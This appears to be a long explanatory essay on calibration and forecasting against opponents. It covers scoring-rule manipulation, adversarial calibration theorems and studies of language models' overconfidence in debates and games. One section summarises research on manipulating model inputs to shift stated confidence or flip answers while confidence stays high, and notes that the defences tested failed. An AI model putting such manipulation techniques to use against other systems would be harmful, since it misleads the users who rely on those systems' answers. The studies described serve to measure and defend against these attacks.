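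Even with separation, a forecaster can sometimes get a better score by lying under ordinary proper scoring rules. Suppose the true chance of a surge is 50% with distancing and 99% without it, and the government chooses whichever option has the lower forecast. An honest forecaster leads it to choose distancing and gets an expected Brier score of 0.25. A dishonest forecaster says a surge is certain with distancing and 99% likely without it. The government then does nothing, so nobody tests the false claim about distancing, and the forecaster gets a better expected score of 0.0099.

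Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. The first, for cases where a known decision-maker acts on the forecast, pays the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker, plus a suitably scaled proper score. In the Covid example, the lie would then reduce the forecaster's payment by a share of the harm from the surge. This remedy requires separation, and the payment has to match what the decision-maker values.

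The second remedy is to score the forecaster only on the gap between the forecast and the true chance that results from announcing it. For the Brier score, this means keeping (*p* − *f*(*p*))² and dropping the term the forecaster can manipulate. With the response in the table, the forecaster would then do best by announcing 76.5%. This remedy can't produce a correct forecast if the response jumps in a way that rules one out.

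Nobody observes *f*(*p*), so the scorer has to estimate the gap from outcomes, and one outcome isn't enough. With two independent outcomes *y*₁ and *y*₂ under the same forecast, each counted as 1 or 0, the product (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂) equals the squared gap on average. A bank with thousands of similar borrowers could collect such pairs, but a presidential election provides only one outcome.

These methods also need people to respond to a given forecast in much the same way each time. Voters may do so, since few of them care whether the forecaster is right. But an opponent who wants the forecast to fail can wait for it and then choose the response that makes it most wrong.

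## What is proved about forecasting against an opponent

Statisticians and game theorists have worked out how well any forecaster can do against an opponent who wants every forecast to fail. Most of their results concern calibration over a long series of yes-or-no events. How well the forecaster can do depends mainly on whether the opponent knows each forecast before acting.

### What a consistent forecaster must believe

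Research on this subject starts from Dawid's theorem that a coherent Bayesian forecaster must expect to be calibrated. Such a forecaster begins with mutually consistent probabilities for every possible course of events and updates them by the rules of probability as events occur.

Suppose the forecaster gives a probability of 99% on each of *n* days. By its own probabilities, the expected gap between outcome and forecast is zero each day, whatever happened before. The gaps therefore behave like winnings from a series of fair bets, and their average has a standard deviation of √(0.99 × 0.01/*n*), which is 0.1 percentage points for 10,000 forecasts. The forecaster must then be about 95% sure that between 98.8% and 99.2% of those forecasts will come true. As *n* grows without limit, it must be certain that the observed frequency will approach 99%.

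The theorem describes what the forecaster believes, not what will happen. For example, a forecaster might name a temperature each evening and give the next day's maximum a 50% chance of exceeding it. If 80% of the maximums over many days turn out higher, an onlooker would conclude that the forecasts are too low, but a coherent forecaster has to attribute this to bad luck. Its original probabilities already settled how it would respond to any record, so correcting its forecasts now would contradict them. Dawid thought the forecaster should correct them anyway, and took this as a reason to doubt that rationality always requires coherence.

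The statistician Joseph Kadane defended the theory in a comment printed with Dawid's paper. Coherence requires only internal consistency, so someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered day is coherent. Kadane added that no finite record can show what will happen in the infinitely long run. Both points limit how much the theorem should reassure anyone other than the forecaster.

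### Why an opponent can defeat any predictable forecaster

Dawid considered it "doubtful, although not impossible" that some coherent forecaster would be calibrated on every possible series of events. Oakes, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled this out in a single page in 1985, and Dawid published a comment on the result. The simplest proof is a game about snow:

1. The forecaster announces the chance of snow tomorrow.
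2. Nature, playing the opponent, makes it snow if the forecast is below 50% and keeps the day dry otherwise.

It always snows after a forecast below 50% and never snows after a forecast of 50% or more. Every row of the reliability table is therefore wrong by at least 50 percentage points, with the forecast too low in the rows below 50% and too high in the rest. Forecasting 50% every day gives the smallest error, while forecasts of 99% and 1% are both wrong by 99 points.

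If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, as an ordinary computer program does, an opponent with a copy of the program can work out the next forecast from the record so far. Keeping the forecast secret does not protect against such an opponent.

Oakes's own proof gives nature slightly less power. When the forecast is *x*, nature sets only the chance of the event, at some value *f*(*x*) that differs from *x*. The function *f* must be discontinuous, because a continuous one would have a fixed point, a forecast where *f*(*x*) = *x*, as with election forecasts.

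Among real opponents, attackers who see an image classifier's confidence before they submit a picture come fairly close to having this much control.

### Whether failure is typical

The snow game shows that every predictable forecaster fails on some series of events. In 1985 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that each one fails on uncountably many series, too many to fit in even an infinite list. Dawid replied that the series on which every forecaster a computer could run fails must still be rare in some sense, because any such forecaster that is coherent gives them a total probability of zero.

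In 2013 the philosopher Gordon Belot argued in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* that failure is the norm by another standard, from topology. In the proof, two players take turns adding as many days as they like to an endless weather record. Player 1 wants a given forecaster to be calibrated on the finished record, and Player 2 wants to prevent this.

Player 2 applies the snow rule on every turn. Suppose that after the first 1,000 days the forecaster has no net error on forecasts below 50% and none on the rest. Another 1,000 days of the snow rule will always produce an average error of at least 25 points in one of those two groups. Player 1 can bring the error back down, but Player 2 raises it again on the next turn, so it never settles at zero. Topologists call a set of records "meagre" if Player 2 can always force the game to produce a record outside it, and they call the records outside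 such a set typical. Every computable forecaster fails on a typical record.

Belot concludes that, on the Bayesian view, rationality requires people to be certain of success at a task in which failure is typical. That year Belot made a parallel argument about whether Bayesians can be sure of converging on the truth, and most of the replies address that version. *Pride and Probability* lists several that change the Bayesian framework:

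- Huttegger avoids distinctions between events that only infinitely many observations could reveal.
- Weatherson lets people hold imprecise probabilities instead of exact ones.
- Elga, and later Nielsen and Stewart, drop the rule that probabilities must add up correctly over infinitely many separate events. This allows a Bayesian to doubt that the evidence will lead to the truth.

*Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that the modest opinions proposed by Elga and by Nielsen and Stewart can converge to certainty in something false. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* rejects Belot's standard as self-defeating because the standard itself requires extreme opinions about matters such as long-run frequencies.

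This last objection is strong. In the same game, Player 2 could follow a long run of snow with an even longer dry spell, and do so again on every turn, so on a typical record the proportion of snowy days never settles. Yet in an endless series of fair coin tosses, the proportion of heads settles at one half with probability 1, so records that are "typical" in this sense can have probability 0. We can't learn from Belot's theorem how often forecasters will fail, and Belot grants that it poses no special problem for practical statisticians. But it is a good reason not to treat a forecaster's certainty about its own calibration as evidence.

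### Randomised forecasts

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra solved the snow game problem with a forecaster that draws each day's probability at random, for example by tossing a coin to choose between 30% and 60%. They proved that such a forecaster can achieve good calibration in the long run with near certainty, whatever the opponent does. The opponent may know the method, the odds of each draw and the whole history, but must act before learning the result of the current draw.

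*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof for a fixed number of days and a fixed grid of forecasts, such as whole percentages.

1. Suppose the opponent had to reveal its plan first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could then calculate the true chance of each event and announce the nearest value on the grid. Over many days, these forecasts would be well calibrated.
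2. The forecaster's error is the opponent's gain. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, neither side in a finite game like this loses anything by committing to its plan first, provided that both may randomise.
3. The forecaster therefore has a randomised plan that does just as well without knowing the opponent's.

This proves that a method exists but doesn't provide one. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes a method simple enough to use by hand. For each value on the grid, the forecaster tracks the excess, which is the number of events that happened after that forecast minus the number the forecast implied. The forecaster then finds two neighbouring values, the lower with a positive excess and the higher with a negative one, and picks between them at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their excesses.

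Suppose a forecaster who works in steps of ten points has said 60% on 50 days, 33 of them wet, and 70% on 40 days, 27 of them wet. The excess of wet days over the number forecast is +3 at 60% and −1 at 70%, so the forecaster should now say 60% with probability 1/4 and 70% with probability 3/4. The squares of the two excesses add up to 10. The table shows how that sum changes on average.

| What the opponent does | Average sum after the next day |
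|---|---|
| Makes it rain, without seeing the draw | 10.26 |
| Keeps it dry, without seeing the draw | 10.61 |
| Sees the draw, then makes it rain after "60%" and keeps it dry after "70%" | 12.06 |

An opponent who can't see the draw will increase one excess on some draws and reduce the other on the rest, and these effects nearly cancel, whereas an opponent who can see it increases an excess every time. A finer grid limits the long-run harm only when the opponent can't see the draw. In that case, a slight variant of the method keeps the long-run error to at most half a grid step, or half a percentage point for forecasts in whole percentages.

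Randomising therefore gives no protection if the opponent reads the forecast before acting, as Belot also points out. It adds no knowledge of the weather either. Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting" because it sets today's forecast to offset past errors.

### Smooth calibration

Ordinary calibration treats forecasts of 29.99% and 30.01% as unrelated. In an example from Foster and Hart's *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2018), it rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. Each forecast is badly wrong on its own, but overall it rains on 90 of the 300 days, which is exactly 30%.

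Smooth calibration combines nearby forecasts before comparing them with the outcomes. One version gives a forecast *c*′ the weight

max(0, 1 − |*c*′ − *c*|/*δ*)

when it checks the forecast *c*. The weight is 1 for an identical forecast and falls steadily to zero at a distance of *δ*.

Deterministic methods can guarantee smooth calibration against any opponent, even one who sees every forecast in advance. In the snow game, the forecaster can alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%. Nature then alternates between dry and snowy days, so it snows half the time, which is close to every forecast.

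Foster and Hart argue that decision-makers lose little by accepting the weaker standard of smooth calibration, because someone whose behaviour changes gradually with the forecast will act almost identically at 49.99% and 50.01%. The argument fails for anyone who uses a sharp threshold. Suppose 9,900 forecasts of 98.99% all come true and 100 forecasts of 99.01% all fail. A person who acts only on forecasts of 99% or more will be wrong every time, even though the forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated in the smooth sense because 99% of them came true overall.

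### How large the errors can be

The theorems so far say that calibration error becomes small eventually. More recent work asks how quickly. Researchers usually measure the total calibration error over *T* forecasts,

sum over each stated probability *p* of |events that happened − *p* × number of forecasts of *p*|.

The classical upper bound grows as *T*^(2/3). Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, explains one way to reach it. With *m* values on the grid, rounding contributes an error of about *T*/*m*, and controlling the errors at all *m* values contributes about √(*mT*). A finer grid reduces the first and increases the second. They balance when *m* is about *T*^(1/3). For a million forecasts, that means 100 grid values and an error of about 10,000 from each source.

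No one improved that bound for more than two decades. Then Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, proved that a smaller exponent is possible by turning the problem into a board game. The board is a row of cells, each representing a range of possible forecasts. One player points to an empty cell, and the other marks it plus or minus to show which way error will build up there. The second player may first erase minuses to the left and pluses to the right, because later forecasts can cancel those errors. For example, if it has rained too often after forecasts of 70%, the forecaster can reduce the excess by saying 70% on a day when the chance is only 60%. The calibration error is smaller when fewer marks remain at the end of the game.

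Dagan and colleagues did not calculate the new exponent. Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit value in October 2026, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*. The table leaves out constant multipliers, so its numbers are only a rough guide.

| Bound | Growth | Total error for a million forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Classical upper bound | *T*^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Upper bound of October 2026 | *T*^0.66294 | about 9,500 |
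| Lower bound | *T*^0.54389 | about 1,800 |

An upper bound is a level of expected error that some randomised method can guarantee not to exceed against every opponent who can't see the current forecast. The lower bound, also from Dagan and colleagues, is a level that no method can beat against every such opponent. Their opponent forces this much error without reacting to the forecasts, so some of this error would remain even if nobody adapted.

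The improvement in the upper bound matters more in theory than in practice. Dai and Fishelson prove that a suitable forecaster exists but give no efficient way to run it. Zhang's method also improves on the classical exponent, though by an unspecified amount. The number of steps it takes grows slightly faster than *T*^3.5, which means more than 10²¹ steps for a million forecasts.

These bounds guarantee very little about near-certain forecasts. If 9,000 of the million forecasts are at 99% and every one of them is wrong, they add 0.99 × 9,000 = 8,910 to the total error. A bound of 9,500 would allow that, provided the other 991,000 forecasts were very well calibrated. For the same bound to guarantee that 99% forecasts fail no more than 2% of the time, about 950,000 of the million forecasts would have to be at 99%. Even with a method that matched the lower bound, 21% of the 9,000 near-certain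 forecasts could fail. A forecaster may do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The rates are better for smooth calibration. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, proved that the best achievable error grows in proportion to √*T*, where *T* is the number of forecasts. They also cite a deterministic method whose forecasts can always be made perfectly calibrated by changes totaling at most 2√*T* + 1, or 2,001 for a million forecasts. That averages at most 0.2 percentage points per forecast, but the bound would still allow about 2,000 forecasts of 99% to all be wrong.

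### How an ignorant forecaster passes the test

The randomised method works without knowledge of the events. Foster and Vohra note that, in the long run, a calibration test cannot distinguish a forecaster who knows no meteorology from one who knows the true chance of rain every day.

An examiner could look for patterns instead. Suppose the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry days, and a forecaster says 50% every day. The forecasts are calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days. They fail if the examiner checks only the days that follow two dry days, because it always rains then. But Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that one randomised method can pass every such check that a computer program could carry out, given unlimited time.

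Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to any test that ends after a fixed number of days and usually passes a forecaster who states the true probabilities. A forecaster who knew nature's plan could state those probabilities and usually pass, so by the same minimax argument, some randomised method usually passes without knowing the plan. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because a random choice among tests that meet these conditions also meets them.

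A user can still act on calibrated forecasts, whatever method produced them, but passing a calibration test doesn't show that the forecaster knows anything about the events.

### Calibeating

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, which is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the observed frequency in its row of the reliability table. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes within each row. It is low if the forecaster groups days with similar outcomes, even if the probabilities attached to the rows are wrong.

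Suppose it rains on every odd day and never on an even day.

| Forecast on odd days | Forecast on even days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster in the last row is miscalibrated but knows exactly which days will be wet, and has a much better Brier score than the calibrated forecaster who always says 50%.

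Calibeating means improving on a forecaster's Brier score by at least its calibration score, while keeping the information in its forecasts. The simplest method replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same forecast. In the example, "75%" becomes 100% and "25%" becomes 0% after each has been used for one day. This is a continuously updated form of recalibration, and it works in the long run for any forecaster and any opponent. With *N* distinct forecasts and *t* days, the improvement falls short of the calibration score by at most *N*(ln *t* + 1)/*t*. For forecasts in whole percentages, this bound is 0.0015 after a million days but 0.10 after 10,000, which is too large to be useful.

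The snow game shows how limited the guarantee is. A forecaster who says 99% every day has a Brier score of 0.98, because it never snows. With the replacement method, the announced forecasts stay near 50% and the score approaches 0.25, which is far better but no better than always saying 50%. The new forecasts also aren't calibrated in the ordinary sense, because from the third day on every second forecast is exactly 50% and it never snows on those days. Foster and Hart also provide a randomised method that calibeats other forecasters and is itself calibrated, but it again works only if the opponent can't see the random draw.

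Calibeating can also be slow to respond to a new opponent. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 past forecasts of 99% came true, and an opponent then makes every later one fail. After 100 failures in a row, the replacement forecast is still 98%, and it takes 1,000 failures to bring it down to 90%. The theorem still holds, because it compares Brier scores over the whole record. Like recalibrating an image classifier, calibeating also doesn't separate attacked inputs from ordinary ones with the same score.

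*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that forecasts calibrated in the usual sense also have small calibration errors under every proper scoring rule with bounded penalties. Calibeating doesn't always carry over from the Brier score to other rules, but the simple replacement method works for bounded rules whose penalties never change too sharply. The method can fail under the log score because, if an event has followed a given forecast every time so far, it replaces that forecast with exactly 100%, and the penalty is infinite the first time the event doesn't happen. Foster and Hart have a modified version for the log score.

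## Language models' confidence in debates and games

The forecasters in these theorems announce a number every day, but a language model produces text, so anyone who wants a probability from it must first choose how to get one.

### Three ways to get a probability

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. This works poorly for longer answers because the model can word the same answer in many ways, which spreads the probability across them. Many companies also don't let users see these probabilities.

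The second way is to ask the model for a percentage. This works for any question, including whether the model will win a debate, but the result depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Obadinma and Zhu (2025) put medical questions to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*. Its confidence averaged 94.0% when they asked only for an answer and a percentage, and 62.5% when they also asked for a percentage at each step of the reasoning. Unless accuracy also fell by about 30 points, at least one of those figures was badly calibrated.

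Some models give the same confidence score almost every time. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that on one set of exam questions, more than 98% of the confidence scores from Google's Gemma 4 31B were exactly 100. In the same study, stated confidence predicted whether a model would decline to answer better than it predicted whether its answer was right.

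The third way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If eight answers out of ten are "B", the confidence is 80%. Telling 99% from 100% takes hundreds of answers. Agreement also shows only that the model is consistent, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 100%.

### A test that needs no judge

Studies of debates and games mostly measure a model's confidence by the percentage it states. To check a predicted win, someone normally has to decide who won, which is difficult for a debate. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had six AI judges decide 60 debates. The judges were unanimous in only 38%, and the side opposing the motion won 72% of the debates, for no clear reason. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026)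 found that, for some AI judges, the order of the arguments determined whether a debate made them more or less accurate.

Prasad and Nguyen therefore relied on the fact that if a debate must have exactly one winner, the two sides' chances of winning add up to 100%. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), OpenAI's o3 won 80% of its debates against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Calibrated forecasts would average 80% for o3 and 20% for Gemini.

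In a single contest, two calibrated players can both be confident if they have different information. For example, two poker players with strong hands may each be right to estimate an 80% chance of winning from the cards they can see. But the two players can't both be confident on average, because over many contests a calibrated player's average forecast equals the share of contests it wins, and the two players' shares add up to 100%.

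Because exactly one side wins, the two sides' forecasts of their own chances should average 50%, and a higher average is overconfidence. If both sides always gave themselves a 99% chance, half of those forecasts would fail, which is 50 times the 1% failure rate they imply.

### What the debaters claimed

Prasad and Nguyen ran the 60 debates between February and May 2025, using ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. The six motions covered subjects such as carbon trading and recall elections for state governors. Each debate had an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After writing each speech, each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on winning and explained its reasoning.

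In each round, neither side saw the other's speech before writing its own, so each model placed its first bet before reading any opposing argument. Prasad and Nguyen also ran three versions, of 60 debates each, in which each model debated a copy of itself.

| Version | Average bet after opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Both sides ended above 50% | Both ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
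| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 100% | 61.7% |
| Copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 95.0% | 35.0% |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Copies whose bets were public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 93.3% | 33.3% |

In the debates between different models, the final bets were on average 33 points too high, and both sides expected to win every time. Across all 240 debates, both sides ended above 50% in 87.5%. (The paper's text gives 61.7%, but its own table adds up to the higher figure.)

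The rise in confidence during the debates is a separate error. Calibrated forecasts, including win probabilities in basketball, can't drift predictably. One debater may have good reason to become more confident after reading the other side's case, but the average over both sides should not change. It rose by 10 points in debates between different models, and by 7 points in debates between copies of the same model that had been told their exact chance of winning.

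Against other models, the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 67.5% to 88.3%, while that of Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 65.4% to 64.0%. Qwen's QwQ-32B ended at 92.8% against other models and 88.4% against its own copies. Since one copy had to lose each debate, 88.4% confidence implies an 11.6% chance of losing when the true rate was 50%. The tables group all bets above 75% together, so they don't show how often both sides were near-certain.

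### Whether the bets were really probabilities

One reason for caution is the betting rules. As the paper describes them, a winner keeps its own bet and takes the opponent's, and a loser forfeits its bet. If a model has a chance *p* of winning, bets *b* and faces an opponent's bet of *o*, its expected gain is

*p* × *o* − (1 − *p*) × *b*,

which is largest when *b* is zero. If the rules instead pay the winner an extra amount equal to its own bet, the best choice is to bet everything whenever *p* is above 50%. Neither reading is a proper scoring rule, so a model that tried to maximize its winnings would not have bet its true probability.

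The models don't seem to have bet this way. Models told that their chance of winning was 50% made opening bets that averaged 50.0%. In debates between different models, when the private reasoning included a numerical estimate, the bet matched it about 91% of the time. The betting format may have raised the figures somewhat, but it probably doesn't explain most of the 33-point excess.

The public version is harder to interpret because the paper describes it as leaving out the 50% figure, but the prompt printed in the appendix includes it.

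Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models' did. Training on human ratings may be one cause of the models' overconfidence, since other researchers have found that such ratings reward confident wording, but Prasad and Nguyen did not test this.

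When copies of the same model debated each other, prompting them to consider why their opponent might win reduced the average rise in confidence from 11.1 percentage points to 3.1. Average confidence still ended at 70.1%, because it started at 67.0%. The prompt mostly kept confidence from growing and did little to reduce the initial overconfidence.

Debate can correct confident mistakes when both sides are looking for the right answer. *CRAwDAD* (2025) had pairs of models discuss questions about cause and effect until they agreed. In 577 cases, the discussion corrected a wrong answer that the first model had given with more than 90% confidence. However, models that stuck to their answer did not become less confident after criticism, and confidence in the agreed answers rose sharply.

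### How manipulation affects stated confidence

An opponent may also be able to alter what a model reads. Obadinma and Zhu tested whether altering questions or instructions could lower a model's stated confidence. The questions covered medicine, common misconceptions and general reasoning. Most of the tests used GPT-3.5 and Meta's small Llama-3-8B, with some checks on larger models.

Two kinds of manipulation lowered the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o by only 4.8 and 6.6 points. They affected 38% and 47% of questions, and confidence on those questions fell by 11 to 12 points. They also changed 13% and 25% of the originally correct answers. Llama-3-8B had the largest average fall in confidence of any model, at 29.5 points.

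Averaging several answers did not make confidence harder to manipulate. On the questions about misconceptions, one manipulation lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence from 86.7% to 82.6% when the model answered once, and from 87.8% to 77.0% when the researchers averaged several of its answers.

The greater danger for someone relying on a near-certain answer is that the answer becomes wrong while confidence stays high. When GPT-3.5 reasoned before answering medical questions, one manipulation lowered its average confidence only from 96.6% to 94.8% but changed 24% of the answers that had been right. On another set of texts, which other researchers had altered to cause mistakes, accuracy fell while average confidence dropped by no more than 5 points. Stated confidence was stable in these tests partly because it depended little on the content. Even when the researchers removed most of the words from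 a question, confidence changed by less than 15 points on average.

Obadinma and Zhu did not test attacks meant to raise models' confidence. They note that such attacks have less room to raise it because the models are already so confident. But as with image classifiers, even a small rise near 100% can matter a lot.

The tested defences helped little. Rewording the input before the model read it often changed the model's confidence even when nobody had tampered with the input, and filters missed most of the manipulated questions.

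### Poker and other games with hidden information

In poker, players must estimate their chances without seeing the opponent's cards. The opponent's bets provide evidence, because players tend to bet more with good cards. Suppose a hand beats 99% of the hands an opponent could hold. If the opponent makes a large bet with every hand that beats it and with 5% of the others, the chance of losing after such a bet is

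0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 16.8%.

A player who ignores the bet would still estimate a 99% chance of winning when the true figure is 83%.

Language models seem prone to this mistake. According to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), they don't appear to consider how likely each possible hand is when deciding how to play. They also vary their play too little, so an opponent can infer their cards. Even the best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.3, misread about 2% of its own hands, usually by getting wrong whether its two cards shared a suit. That error rate is about twice the failure rate that a 99% forecast allows, though a misread suit often doesn't affect who wins.

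In *PokerSkill* (2026), tables written by poker experts improved the play of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The tables specify how aggressively to play each type of hand, so the improvement doesn't show that the models estimate their chances of winning more accurately.

*Poker Arena* (2026) compares a model's stated chance of winning a hand with one computed by simulation. This measure is too coarse for near-certain forecasts because it converts the strongest verbal description, "monster", to 85%, and a model can score fairly well even if its estimates are off by about 25 percentage points on average.

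*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) reports that year's most detailed test of confidence in a game. The test uses a form of chess in which each side has one secretly royal piece, and capturing it wins the game. Players can secretly transfer royal status to another piece during play. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal.

Over 80 games, Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces to which it had given a probability of at least 50%. A calibrated model would have been right about at least 31 of them on average, but it was right about one. Other models did better in much smaller samples:

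| Model | Correct / confident captures |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2 / 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 / 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, allowed longer responses | 4 / 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 / 8 |

These captures were an unusually hard sample, because a piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be royal. Joshi also found that no method reliably beat chance at locating the royal piece, even one with full access to the game's internal state. The model could not have been expected to find the piece, but it could have given low probabilities. Spreading the probability evenly over the enemy's pieces would have produced a Brier score of 0.020 at these and other captures, compared with the model's 0.145.

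The game's result can hide such errors. In one game, Flash-Lite gave a 70% chance that the royal piece was on one square, a 20% chance that it was on another, and no chance that it was on a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won because that piece was royal.

The opponent in Joshi's study followed fixed rules and did not respond to the model's beliefs. Players do respond to one another in Mafia, a game of secret roles and deception. The case studies in *MafiaScope* (2026) include confident mistakes about other players' roles but don't show how common such mistakes are.

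A model can play well without forecasting its opponent's actions well. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), training that improved a model's results left it poor at estimating how likely its opponent was to take a given action. Its average squared error fell from 0.168 to 0.131, but giving the same probability every time would have produced an error of 0.052. Training directly on the correct probabilities reduced the error to 0.010 on another set of matches, where a constant guess had an error of 0.059. That model also received a description of how the opponent behaved, which a player facing a real opponent would not have.

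### From questions to contests

Models differ greatly in how readily they guess, even when there is no opponent. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched a test of expert knowledge that lets models decline to answer. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model does not answer correctly.

In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort, so the same model can guess almost three times as often when its effort setting changes. The 4% rate was the lowest listed, and Gemini 4 Argon matched it at high effort.

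These rates measure how often a model guesses, not how well calibrated it is. If two models each answered 60% of the questions correctly, one with a rate of 59% would be wrong in about 28% of the answers it gave, and one with a rate of 4% would be wrong in 2.6%. Even the second model's answers would therefore not be near-certain without further evidence.

Language models can forecast contests reasonably well when they are not competing in them. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averaged seven models' forecasts for 104 soccer matches and found the averages roughly calibrated, though with wide margins of error. The teams were not responding to the models.

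Models can forecast their own success poorly even without an opponent. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open problems in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its forecasts averaged 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3% of the problems. Part of the gap may arise because the model chose the problems, as an AI agent does when it chooses which markets to trade in.

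There is little evidence on whether models that are well calibrated on questions are also well calibrated in contests. Prasad and Nguyen cite research in which reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, expressed their confidence better on factual questions. In the debates, they found no link between a model's overconfidence and its size, its scores on standard tests or whether it was a reasoning model. With only ten models, they could have missed a moderate link. Joshi's results suggest some connection, because ConfidenceBench had already rated Flash-Lite the worst calibrated of its 15 models on ordinary questions, but that is a single case.

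Testing a model on isolated positions can also be misleading. Flash-Lite gave a valid move and a valid set of probabilities 89% of the time when Joshi showed it single positions, but only 61% of the time in full games.

A model can state calibrated confidence and still act unwisely. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models often described their uncertainty accurately but acted as if mistakes carried almost no penalty, even when the penalties were severe. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a similar gap between stated beliefs and moves in games. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), the probabilities that capable models state are informative, but the models' actions don't always follow from those probabilities and their instructions. A model's losses in a contest therefore don't reliably measure its calibration.

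A better test would measure the same current models when they answer questions, when they face copies of themselves and when they face opponents trained to exploit them. None of these studies includes all three. The debaters date from early 2025, and Joshi's opponent did not adapt. Supporting a model's 99% forecasts would also take about 300 such contests without a loss, by the rule of three. Good results against copies would not be enough, because KataGo's estimates were far more accurate in self-play than against an opponent trained to beat it. The language models in the debates were overconfident even against their own copies.

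## How to set, state and act on confidence when others respond

People who use near-certain forecasts seldom have results from tests against a determined opponent, so they usually have to decide without them how far to lower a forecast. A simple way to do this is to average over two possibilities:

*P* = *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *r*.

Here *p* is the stated probability, *s* is the chance that the model's record holds for the case, and *r* is the chance that the model is right if the record doesn't hold.

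Suppose a model assigns a prediction a probability of 99.9%. A user is 95% sure that the model's record applies (*s*) and expects it to be right half the time otherwise (*r*). Then *P*, the probability that the model is right, is 97.4%. A contract that costs 98 cents and pays $1 if the model is right would gain an average of 1.9 cents at 99.9%, but loses an average of 0.6 cents at 97.4%. If an opponent steers cases towards the model's errors, so that *s* is 60% and *r* is 5%, *P* is about 62% and the same contract loses an average of 36 cents.

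### Where the formula comes from

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applied this rule to scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Ord and colleagues note that the same correction lowers very high estimates.

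The blogger Scott Alexander (2010) made a similar argument in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, about an imaginary election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Programming errors and mislabelled results are far more common than one in a billion. Alexander argues that a broken model leaves you with whatever you believed before you saw it, perhaps 50% for a two-candidate race, so allowing for errors lowers the incumbent's chances even though a bug could also have made the figure too low. Allowing for errors makes no difference to a fair-looking lottery with a billion tickets, because learning that someone had rigged it would not make any particular player more likely to win.

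Unlike a bug, which affects right and wrong answers alike, an opponent looks for the wrong ones, so *r* can be far below the user's starting belief. KataGo won only 2.7% of its games against the program trained to beat it. Someone who sees KataGo estimate a 99% chance of winning, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the other player has learned its weaknesses as well as that program did, should put KataGo's chance of winning at about 89%.

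The table shows *P* for a stated probability of 99.9%. The first column of results might apply to a model that is merely out of date.

| Chance that the record holds (*s*) | *r* = 90% | *r* = 50% | *r* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
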